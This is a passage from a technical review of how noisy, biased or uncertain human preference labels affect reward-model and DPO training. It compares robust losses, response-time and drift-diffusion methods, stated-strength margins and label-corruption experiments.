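The third step is there because a prompt can be valuable even if its label is wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination.

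The loss in the first step is mostly a term equal to σ(−Δ), the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. Let u be this probability for a correct label. For a reversed label it is 1 − u, so the average with flip rate ε is

(1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u) = ε + (1 − 2ε)u

This is lowest wherever u is lowest, so flipped labels don't change the best answer, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. However, the term is lowest when the model is certain of whatever the majority chose, so training pushes the model to treat a 60 to 40 split between people as 100 to 0. ROPO keeps a small share of the standard loss, partly to soften this effect.

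Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the summarisation task with DPO and with ROPO, and measured how often its summaries beat the dataset's preferred ones. When they flipped 40 percent of the labels, the win rate fell from 63.0 to 49.6 percent with DPO, but only from 79.0 to 75.8 percent with ROPO. They take ROPO's 16-point lead with no added flips as a sign that the original data contained many errors. But ROPO also adds new comparisons, which could help even if every label were right. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, ROPO's loss and filter scored 89.4 percent without the new comparisons, below DPO's 90.6 percent, and ROPO overtook DPO only with them.

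The filter is also imprecise. In one test with artificially flipped labels, 60 percent of the pairs with the highest losses had been flipped, and the rest had their original labels. For DPO, about 34 percent had been flipped.

RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues use to estimate annotators' reliability, keeps every pair and weights each label by w, the probability that it is correct. It alternates between two steps:

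1. Calculate w for each label from the model's current prediction and the annotator's estimated reliability η, using the formula in the last section.
2. Train the model with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on its reverse, and update each annotator's η to the average w of her labels.

In practice, RE-PO carries out both steps on small batches and moves η a tenth of the way towards each batch's average. If the dataset doesn't identify annotators, it treats all the labels as one person's, and 1 − η estimates the overall flip rate. The two steps maximise the same likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used, but RE-PO learns the flip rate instead of assuming it.

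Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a reference model's. The largest gain was Mistral-7B's, whose length-corrected win rate rose from 28.5 percent with DPO to 35.5 percent with RE-PO when η started at 0.9. Starting η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9 and 31.4 percent, less than half of the improvement. On MultiPref, where each annotator had a separate η, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. In two of the eight combinations of model and training method, simple smoothing had a higher length-corrected win rate than RE-PO.

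The losses differ most in how they treat a label that contradicts the model. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the scores towards agreeing with it, using ε = 0.2 and Liang and colleagues' setting for ROPO's loss. The columns show the lead the model currently gives the recorded winner.

| Loss | Lead of 2 | Lead of 0 | Lead of −2 | Lead of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
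| Smoothed | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Corrected | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Likelihood (and RE-PO with η = 0.8) | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| ROPO, before filtering | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Under the standard and corrected losses, the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the most influence on training. Under the likelihood loss, they have almost none. In RE-PO, the net push toward the recorded choice is w minus the model's own probability for that choice, which stays positive as long as η, the annotator's estimated reliability, is above 0.5. The push therefore weakens for improbable labels, but it reverses only when η is below 0.5. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, describe RE-PO as reversing training for improbable labels in general.

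*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and reverses individual labels. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares the model's lead for each recorded winner with the average lead across recent pairs. It then divides the label's weight between three possibilities. The weight on a correct label trains the model as usual, the weight on a flipped label favours the other response, and the weight on a tie discourages any gap between the two.

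Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained this way beat ordinary DPO in an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons. The corrected loss came next with 55.5 percent. RE-PO scored 49.2 percent and ROPO 46.7 percent, both slightly worse than DPO, so the gains reported in the original papers don't always appear in other tests. Cho and colleagues used a single fixed recipe for each method, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Another reward model scored the answers in these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller set, PLC-DPO and ROPO were almost level on AlpacaEval 2, at 56.75 and 56.5 percent.

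PLC-DPO's weights aren't reliable estimates of how many labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5 percent of labels, the method put 26.5 percent of its total weight on "flipped". Natural errors in the data could explain some of that. Relative scoring could too, because the method treats a label as suspicious if the model agrees with it less than with most others. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the method rated a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

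All these methods use the current model to judge labels, so they can reinforce its mistakes. If the model learns early in training to favour long answers, labels that prefer short answers will look wrong. The methods then reduce the influence of those labels or reverse them, and the model favours long answers more strongly. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it with the warm-up and a limit on low-confidence corrections.

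### Mislabelling and uncertainty

Whether labels need correcting at all depends on how errors change with the size of the gap. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish two kinds of noisy data:

- ε-mislabelled data: each label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the gap.
- ω-uncertain data: the annotator picks the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), so errors become more common as the gap shrinks.

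Here ω is the inverse of the earlier β, so ω = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Easy pairs distinguish the two kinds. At a difference of 6, annotators with ω = 2 make the contrary choice 5 percent of the time, while a flip rate of 0.2 produces contrary choices 20 percent of the time.

Im and Li prove that ordinary training can tolerate a lot of either kind. They study a simplified problem in which the prompts form two clusters, the right answer is one token for the first cluster and another token for the second, and training stops early. The proof covers DPO and several related losses. As long as

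ε ≤ ½ − C × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and C is smaller when the clusters are tighter, the share of new cases that the model gets wrong stays under a limit that doesn't depend on ε at all. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 makes the required distance from one half about seven times smaller. If the clusters are loose or the data are few, errors rise much sooner. For uncertain data, they convert ω into an equivalent flip rate, and nearly the same result holds.

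Their experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's own attitudes, and the results depended in the same way on how separate the two clusters were. Learning from these statements is easier than learning from chatbot responses, where pairs don't fall into two groups with one right answer each. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reaches a compatible conclusion for Bradley-Terry noise. Its theory predicts that reward improves in the same pattern as with noiseless labels, but only once there are more comparisons.

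Treating annotators' uncertainty as mislabelling overcorrects. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and never mislabel a choice, but the developer assumes that 10 percent of choices are mislabelled. If the better response's true score is 2 higher, annotators choose it 88 percent of the time. The correction turns this into (0.88 − 0.1)/0.8, or 98 percent, which implies a difference of 3.7. For a true difference of 3, the corrected share would be 107 percent, so no finite difference fits and training pushes the scores apart without limit.

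### Where the flip rate comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the flip rate ε. In practice they choose it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on choices held back from training. The held-back choices contain flips too, but random flips affect all candidate models alike, so the best model should still score highest if there are enough choices.

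Using the disagreement rate as ε would be a mistake. Liang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of labels in preference datasets are noisy. Close comparisons could produce rates that high without any flips, as the 33.6 percent above shows, and so could differences in taste. A better estimate of ε would come from pairs so one-sided that hardly anyone could sincerely choose the worse response. Contrary choices on those pairs come almost entirely from flips, though the flip rate may differ on other pairs if annotators are more or less attentive there.

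The flip rate may also differ from pair to pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider a fixed rate unrealistic because long or difficult texts should cause more errors. They estimate a separate flip rate, ε, for each pair from the responses' length, how predictable the text is to the model, and how far apart the model scores them. If the estimated ε is 0.5, the label has no effect on training, and above 0.5, training favours the rejected response. The estimate must rely on a limited set of features, because if each pair could have any flip rate, any choice could be explained as a flip.

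### When the errors lean one way

Most of these methods assume that flips are equally likely in both directions, but context effects violate this assumption. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by Δ = 1, so that annotators who read both carefully pick it 73 percent of the time. Suppose also that 40 percent of those who would pick the short answer are put off by its length and choose the long one, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. The short answer's share then falls to 0.6 × 73 percent, or about 44 percent.

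Standard training now wrongly ranks the long answer higher, with a difference of −0.25, and correcting for flips makes the error worse. A developer who knew the exact proportion of reversed labels, 29 percent, would calculate a corrected share of (0.44 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.58), or about 35 percent, which implies a difference of −0.61. The formula is designed for flips that pull the shares towards 50 percent, so it moves them further from 50 percent.

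Sun and colleagues state a weaker condition that is enough for learning the right order of responses. Annotators must be right at least half the time, whatever the gap in quality between the two responses, and more often as the gap grows. Random flips and mistakes on close comparisons both satisfy this condition, but a one-way error that makes most of the recorded choices wrong does not.

Methods that look for individual errors have a similar problem. If most labels favour long answers, the model learns to favour them too, and correct labels that favour shorter answers then look like errors. ROPO would tend to drop these labels, RE-PO would give them less influence and PLC-DPO could reverse them. The features that Xu and colleagues use don't help either. They include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so the method can learn that people make more errors when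 lengths differ greatly, but not that the errors favour the longer response. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the bias, because a model that had learned it would predict the held-back choices better.

A model with two flip rates can represent such errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows one rate for each direction, and both can depend on the content. In the example, a developer who knew that 40 percent of choices for the short answer had flipped and none of the others had could divide 44 percent by 0.6 and recover the 73 percent. But the developer can't work out those two rates from the choices alone, because a real taste for long answers could produce the same 44 percent. Order effects are easier to handle because shuffling turns them into errors roughly unrelated to content, the kind these methods were built for.

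Few tests of robust methods include errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is an exception, testing both random label flips and flips based on length that make shorter answers appear better. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could reverse, and it predicted preferences more accurately than earlier robust methods under both kinds of flip.

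### Minority views treated as errors

Choices made by a consistent minority can look the same as randomly flipped labels. Suppose 80 percent of annotators find a joke about religion harmless and always choose the response that contains it, while 20 percent find it hurtful and always choose the other one. With no allowance for flips, the Bradley-Terry model gives the joke a lead of 1.39, which reflects the divided opinion. With the flip rate ε set to 0.2, the formula allows a share of at most 80 percent, so the best fit is an infinite lead. This fit implies that every annotator prefers the response with the joke and treats the minority's choices as mistakes.

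Learning the flip rate from the data doesn't avoid this. If each pair has one label and people divide the same way on many similar prompts, the minority's choices appear as scattered labels that contradict a pattern, as slips do. RE-PO with one reliability for the whole dataset can explain them just as well by assuming a 20 percent error rate. Liang and colleagues recognise part of the problem, suggesting that the softer probabilities of standard DPO might avoid discrimination against minorities. But ROPO's filter still removes the labels that fit the model worst. If every prompt in a dataset divided people this way, dropping the worst-fitting 20 percent could remove every choice the minority made.

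## What do response times, stated strength and repeated answers add?

A recorded choice shows which response won, but not by how much. An annotator who picks the correct answer about South Africa's president leaves the same kind of record as one who slightly prefers one poem about a goldfish to another. Knowing the strength of a preference is useful because differences in value add up. If response A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, we can infer that B is better than C without asking anyone to compare them.

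The strength of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The safe action is better if people only slightly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, but the risk may be worth taking if they strongly prefer it.

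Training a reward model on choices alone captures some information about how strong preferences are, because the scores must fit many pairs at once. In simulations with known values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that after standard training on 50 choices, the sizes of the learned score gaps had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true sizes. Developers can learn more by timing annotators, asking how much better the chosen response is, or collecting more than one answer per pair.

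### The drift-diffusion model

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between A and B in four steps:

1. The person takes in the two options. This is called non-decision time.
2. Evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random. On average it drifts at a rate v, the difference in value between A and B.
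3. The person picks A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, a, and B if it first reaches the lower boundary, −a.
4. The response time is the non-decision time plus the time taken to reach a boundary.

A larger difference in value makes choices faster and more consistent, because the evidence accumulates more directly toward the boundary for the higher-valued response. A more cautious person needs more evidence before choosing (a higher *a*), which makes her slower but also more consistent.

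If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. In a short time dt, the evidence changes by a normally distributed amount with mean v dt and variance dt. The average of e^(−2v × evidence) then stays constant, because the drift lowers it exactly as much as the random movement raises it. It starts at 1, and it ends at e^(−2av) if the person picks A or e^(2av) if she picks B. If p is the probability of picking A,

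p e^(−2av) + (1 − p) e^(2av) = 1, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−2av)) = σ(2av).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference Δ of 2av. The evidence drifts at rate v and ends at a(2p − 1) on average, so the average decision time is a(2p − 1)/v, or a² when v is zero.

The table uses a boundary of 1. The last column shows how many choices without response times you would need to learn as much about the size of the gap as you would from one choice with its time, if the boundary is known.

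| Reward difference Δ | Picks the better response | Average decision time | Untimed choices equal to one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong, because people then nearly always choose the same way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips are identical as choices, but customers are quicker to skip the products they dislike most.

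Comparisons of chatbot responses are often much closer. The earlier figure for InstructGPT's labelers, which assumes they all had the same values, was a Δ of 1.65. At that Δ, a timed choice is worth about 1.5 untimed ones.

### Tests with simulated times

Li, Zhang and colleagues studied a system that asks one person a series of questions and must identify her favourite option within a time limit. Their method divides the average choice, counting A as +1 and B as −1, by the average decision time. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals v/a. For a Δ of 2 in the table, the ratio is 0.76/0.76 = 1, the correct v.

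Researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person in three datasets of real food choices, from 42, 31 and 39 people, then simulated new choices and response times from the fitted models. In all three datasets, the method misidentified the favourite less often when it used response times. Since the simulated people followed exactly the model that the method assumes, this shows what response times could add if the model were right.

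In the simulations, concentrating on close pairs also gave worse results than choosing pairs without regard to closeness when the total time was fixed. Each answer about a close pair gives a choice-only method more information, but people take longer to answer.

Averaging works best when people answer the same question repeatedly, which annotators rarely do. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a loss that needs only one timed choice per pair:

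[Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt]²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the observed response time, t is the predicted average time for that pair, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the value difference and r is the improved estimate. Suppose t is 0.76 and r₀ is 1. If the annotator picks A after 0.5 time units, the loss is lowest at r = 1.66, but if she takes 1.5 units to pick A, it is lowest at r = 0.34. The standard loss would be the same for both choices.

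The loss is called robust because it tolerates errors in the two preliminary estimates. With enough data, the remaining error in r is the error in r₀ multiplied by (1 − true average time/t). If r₀ is 20 percent too high and t is 10 percent too high, r is less than 2 percent too high. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time would give an error of 9 percent.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images with their text prompts. For the images, an existing model called PickScore supplied the "true" values, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times, so the test used no human choices or times. The new loss recovered the values more accurately than standard training did, but this again tests the method under its own assumptions.

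### Tests with human times

Two studies tested such methods on response times from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) fitted a model to 100 choices from each person and predicted 40 others. On average, 6 percent of the predictions were wrong, and a model trained on choices alone did worse. Adding response times also changed the estimated preferences, making people appear more patient.

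In May 2026, Echenique and colleagues used response times to estimate the average preference of people who differ, which anonymous choices alone can't reveal. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, designed so that a person's weighted choices average to her value difference v, however large v is. Averaging over everyone then gives the average v, even if each person chooses only once.

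In the earlier Pell Grant example, with a boundary of 1, the majority, whose preference is slight, would take 0.77 time units on average to choose, and the minority, whose preference is strong, would take 0.20. A choice made in 0.20 units gets about 11 times the weight of one made in 0.77, so the minority's strong preference counts for more.

The test on real data pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences separately from that person's choices and averaged the results to get a target. They then tried to recover the target from anonymous choices. They compared the relative importance of money and delay, expressed as a direction in a two-dimensional space. With 5,000 choices, the new method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, an error of about 3.6 degrees. The Bradley-Terry model's estimate had a similarity of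 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees. The improvement is small because the standard method was already close.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a reward model can't adapt to a new person from examples of her choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and needs her response times. The proof covers a simplified one-layer model that averages the examples and applies a fixed linear rule to the result. In the same setting, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's preferences from enough choices, so the theorem shows a limit of the simplified model rather than of choice data.

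### What else makes an annotator slow

Reading two chatbot responses takes much longer than looking at two snacks. In the food datasets that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, the estimated non-decision time never exceeded two seconds. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read two 200-word responses, and the decision may take only a few seconds more. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks, whereas researchers often treat it as constant for images.

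Other causes of slow or fast answers can mislead a method too:

- Caution: a careful annotator takes longer over every pair. The method for differing annotators assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so it would underestimate her preferences.
- Distraction: an annotator who answers the phone appears to find the pair close.
- Carelessness: an annotator who clicks without reading appears to have strong preferences, and a method that gives quick choices more weight will count her random clicks most.
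- Difficulty: a long decision may mean that the responses are hard to compare, even if one is much better.

ResponseRank deals with some of these problems by using only the order of the response times. It groups comparisons made by the same annotator on texts of similar length. Within each group, it assumes that a quicker choice reflects a stronger preference, and trains the reward model to give the two responses in that pair a larger gap in reward. This means a naturally slow annotator is compared only with herself, and a delay such as a ten-minute phone call affects only the answer's place in the order.

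For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ (the quicker choice) and s₂ (the slower one), the probability that training tries to maximise is

[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)]

Gaps of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.49, while gaps of 1 and 2 give 0.22. A comparison with gap s that is alone in its group contributes the usual Bradley-Terry probability, e^s/(e^s + 1), so developers can mix timed and untimed choices.

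With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched standard training using 61 to 83 percent of the data. The accuracy gain was smallest, from 76.3 to 77.7 percent, when the drift-diffusion model generated the times. In a simpler simulation with less noise in the times, accuracy rose from 76.9 to 80.8 percent.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real annotation times from MultiPref. They trained reward models with different measures of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with prompts and responses from outside the training data.

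| Measure of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 |

Human response times did no better than a random order, and both made the reward model worse. An annotator's times had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts, but only −0.08 with how strongly the four annotators agreed. People should be quicker when the choice is clear, so a negative correlation is expected, but this one is very weak, and it weakened further to −0.05 when only texts of similar length were compared.

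MultiPref's recorded times covered much more than the choice, because they included the time annotators spent judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and giving reasons. Showing both texts first and then timing only a forced choice between them might give better results, but the times would not capture the decision if people make up their minds while reading. So far, the evidence that response times help comes from simulations and from choices between options people can take in at a glance.

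### Asking how much better

A developer can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer one response over the other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with its five-point scale, and the retest suggested that people repeat a "much better" judgement more often than a "slightly better" one.

A margin loss builds the answer into training. It replaces −log σ(Δ) with

−log σ(Δ − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Meta used this loss for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. Its annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). One version set the margins at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and another tripled them. Margins helped the reward model most on pairs with a clear difference, while the larger ones made it less accurate on similar responses.

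If the score gap is 1, one more label for the winner pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin widens the gap further before it levels off. But the gap then no longer matches the choice probabilities. If annotators pick A 88 percent of the time, standard training settles at a gap of 2. If they also mark every choice "much better" and the margin is 1, training settles at 2.9, which would normally mean that people pick A 95 percent of the time.

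People also use the scale differently, so one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". ResponseRank therefore compares stated strengths only within one annotator's answers. Its gain of 0.6 points over standard training could easily be chance. The gain may be small partly because annotators said "slightly" more often than "clearly", which left a third of the comparisons with nothing to be ranked against.

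Agreement gave the largest gain, 3.0 points, but it measures a group's preference rather than one person's. Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtract the total for one response from the total for the other, and divide by four. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score for A is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. If two people clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, the score is 0, the same as if all four had reported a tie, so the score can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

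The gain also depends on how training uses the agreement score. When the researchers used the score as a target probability in the Bradley-Terry loss instead of as a ranking, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could again be due to chance.

### Ties and "unsure"

About 26 percent of the MultiPref annotations that Kaufmann and colleagues used were ties, which they left out of training. They note that ties could instead serve as evidence of a small difference.

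A simple extension of the Bradley-Terry model does this. The annotator picks a response only if it seems better by more than some threshold h, and otherwise reports a tie:

P(A) = σ(Δ − h), P(B) = σ(−Δ − h), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

With a threshold of 0.5, people report a tie 24 percent of the time when the gap Δ is 0, 11 percent when it is 2 and 2 percent when it is 4. A tie is about 13 times as likely for equal responses as for a gap of 4. More thresholds can separate "slightly better" from "much better". The probability of picking A has the same form as in the margin loss, but this model also gives a probability to every other answer, so the gaps still predict how people choose.

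"About the same" and "unsure" need separate buttons, because only the first is evidence that the gap between the responses is small. An annotator who can't follow either of two mathematical proofs may be unsure even though one is wrong. Treating her answer as a tie would teach the reward model that a correct proof is no better than an incorrect one. It would be better to send the pair to someone who can judge it.

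### Another label or another pair?

Repeated answers can also show how strong a preference is, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, but it takes many of them. If the true Δ is 2, an estimate from ten independent answers to the same question has a standard error of about 1.

For training, a developer with a fixed number of labels usually does better to label new pairs than to label the same pairs again. Suppose each label is right 80 percent of the time and errors are independent. With 3,000 labels, the developer could label 3,000 pairs once, or label 1,000 pairs three times and take the majority label, which would be right about 90 percent of the time.

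Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit for random flips that depends on the number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the share of wrong labels. This suggests comparing these plans by that product, which is 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080 for single labels and 1,000 × 0.63 = 630 for majorities. By this measure, single labels are worth about 1.7 times as much.

Labelling each pair three times can be the better plan when new pairs are expensive, such as when experts have to write the prompts. In this example, it becomes better once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one label.

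Kaufmann and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, although they didn't set out to measure this tradeoff. They report that training with agreement matched standard training on RewardBench 2 with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But each of those pairs had four labels, so the method used about 2.8 times as many labels.

Because they also trained on smaller parts of the data, we can compare the two plans with about the same number of labels.

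| Labels | RewardBench 2 | MultiPref test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label on every training pair | 52.6 | 70.9% |
| Four labels on 20% of the pairs | 37.7 | 74.5% |
| Four labels on 30% of the pairs | 41.2 | 75.0% |

On RewardBench 2, adding new pairs raised scores far more than adding labels to existing pairs. Standard training on single labels scored 37.7 with 20 percent of the pairs and 40.8 with 30 percent, so the three extra labels per pair added almost nothing. Repeated labels did better on unseen pairs from MultiPref, but much of their lead disappeared when the researchers stopped standard training after two passes through the data instead of three, which raised its accuracy to 74.2 percent.

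The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of new pairs on RewardBench 2. All the models were trained for the same number of passes through their data, so those with fewer pairs also had less training. The agreement method also took the winner from one randomly chosen annotator and used the other three labels only to estimate the strength of the preference.

Repeated labels are more useful in the test set, where noisy labels limit the score even a perfect reward model can reach. In the example above, taking the majority of three labels raises that limit from 80 to 90 percent, which makes it easier to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one.

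## How much do unreliable choices harm the trained model?

Random errors do limited harm if there is enough data, because they average out. Errors that consistently favor the same kind of response don't average out, so the model learns them as if they were preferences. Most experiments that deliberately corrupt labels test only random errors, the less harmful kind.

### What random errors cost

Random flips shrink a response's lead without reversing it. Suppose careful annotators choose response A over response B 60 percent of the time. If a random 20 percent of their clicks go to the response they didn't intend, A's share falls to 56 percent. Flipping a fraction ε of clicks multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here.

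A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. With 100 labels, the standard error of A's share is about 5 points. Flips cut A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 6, which raises the chance that the majority favours B from about 2% to about 11%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so restoring the original reliability takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 278 instead of 100.

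| Labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with no flips | Clean labels that 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

The error limit that Chowdhury and colleagues prove implies the same multiplier, and Im and Li find that the amount of data needed grows at least this fast when the two kinds of prompt are hard to tell apart. This multiplier applies to finding out which response has the higher reward. Measuring a large reward gap accurately requires a larger increase in labels. For a reward difference of 3 and a flip rate of 20 percent, it takes about 11 times as many labels as it would with no flips.

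Since most pairs have only one label, training averages the labels of similar pairs. This works less well if the model is trained on the same few labels many times, because it can then memorise the mistakes.

### Why a shared bias stays

Suppose annotators pick the longer response without reading in 10 percent of comparisons, rather than misclicking at random. They would have picked the longer one anyway in about half of these, so only about 5 percent of the labels are wrong. But among responses of equal quality, the longer one wins 55 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model.

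As with the bonus for the response shown first, collecting more labels would measure this bias more precisely but not remove it. Systematic errors in 5 percent of labels can therefore distort the ranking more than random errors in 20 percent.

Training the language model can increase the distortion. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep long answers, and reinforcement learning can push the model towards answers longer than any the annotators saw. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the general point that this stage amplifies a reward model's errors.

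### Wu's corruption experiments

After the choice blindness experiment, Wu tested how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. The training data were 160,800 response pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs, chosen at random.

Wu then trained two reward models for one pass through the data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2 (2 billion). Wu ran each condition five times with the smaller model and three times with the larger. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

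Wu's main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. On a curve fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halves when 16.3 percent of labels are swapped, and the larger model's halves at 32.6 percent.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, changed much less. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent, which still left it above 61 percent. It fell to chance only with 50 percent of labels swapped, when the labels contain no information.

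Changes in how a reward model ranks responses matter more than smaller margins between their scores. If every margin shrinks by the same factor, the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty for drifting from the original model. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. That share rose to 20 percent with 30 percent of labels swapped and 44 percent with half swapped.

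At 10 percent, about 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, so these changes almost cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Two clean models trained from different random starting points would probably also disagree on some close pairs.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption. Two models aren't enough to show this, especially since they also differ in architecture and learning rate. If a model fitted the recorded choices exactly, swapping 25 percent of the labels would at least halve every gap. The larger model's 32.6 percent may therefore partly reflect how far its training had progressed.

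Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the labels were already wrong before the swaps, based on 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. If the figure was 15 percent, swapping a random 16.3 percent of the labels would leave about 26 percent wrong.

The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 in the model trained with 30 percent of choices swapped, even though random swaps don't favour long responses. A likely reason is that length is easier to learn from weak evidence than subtler qualities are.

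### Flipping close pairs

Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels, selecting pairs by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins changed both models little, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins left almost no signal. After the small-margin swaps, the smaller model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently from the clean model, compared with 23 percent after the large-margin swaps.

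If this finding holds in general, it is worrying, because people contradict themselves most on close pairs. But it is hard to reconcile with the standard loss. Suppose annotators pick the better response 55 percent of the time on close pairs and 95 percent on clear ones. Swapping every label lowers the share of correct labels from 55 to 45 percent on close pairs and from 95 to 5 percent on clear ones, so swapping the clear pairs should harm the model far more.

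Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most of the learning signal. They do when the labels are correct, but a swapped label changes the scores more on a clear pair than on a close one. The result needs replication. Wu also swapped the labels on all the close pairs, so the experiment doesn't imitate unsure annotators, who would label about half of them correctly.

### Choosing answers with a corrupted reward model

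To test whether corrupted scores lead to worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked from sets of 1 to 64 of these answers, and the clean reward model scored the picks.

Answers picked by a clean reward model scored 0.335 higher than random answers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means people would prefer the picked answer about 58 percent of the time. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50 percent corruption.

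Every corrupted model still gave higher scores to the answers it selected as N grew. This has to happen even if the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of 32. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will see them rise whether or not the answers get better.

This test used the clean reward model as its reference rather than people, so it measures how far corruption moves the picks away from what the original labels favour. If those labels already favoured long or confident answers, the clean model would reward them too. Wu also notes that best-of-N is a simplified stand-in for full training, which could do more damage.

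### Earlier results on language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how unreliable choices affect a trained language model. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and chat responses. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to supply the correct labels, and later to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

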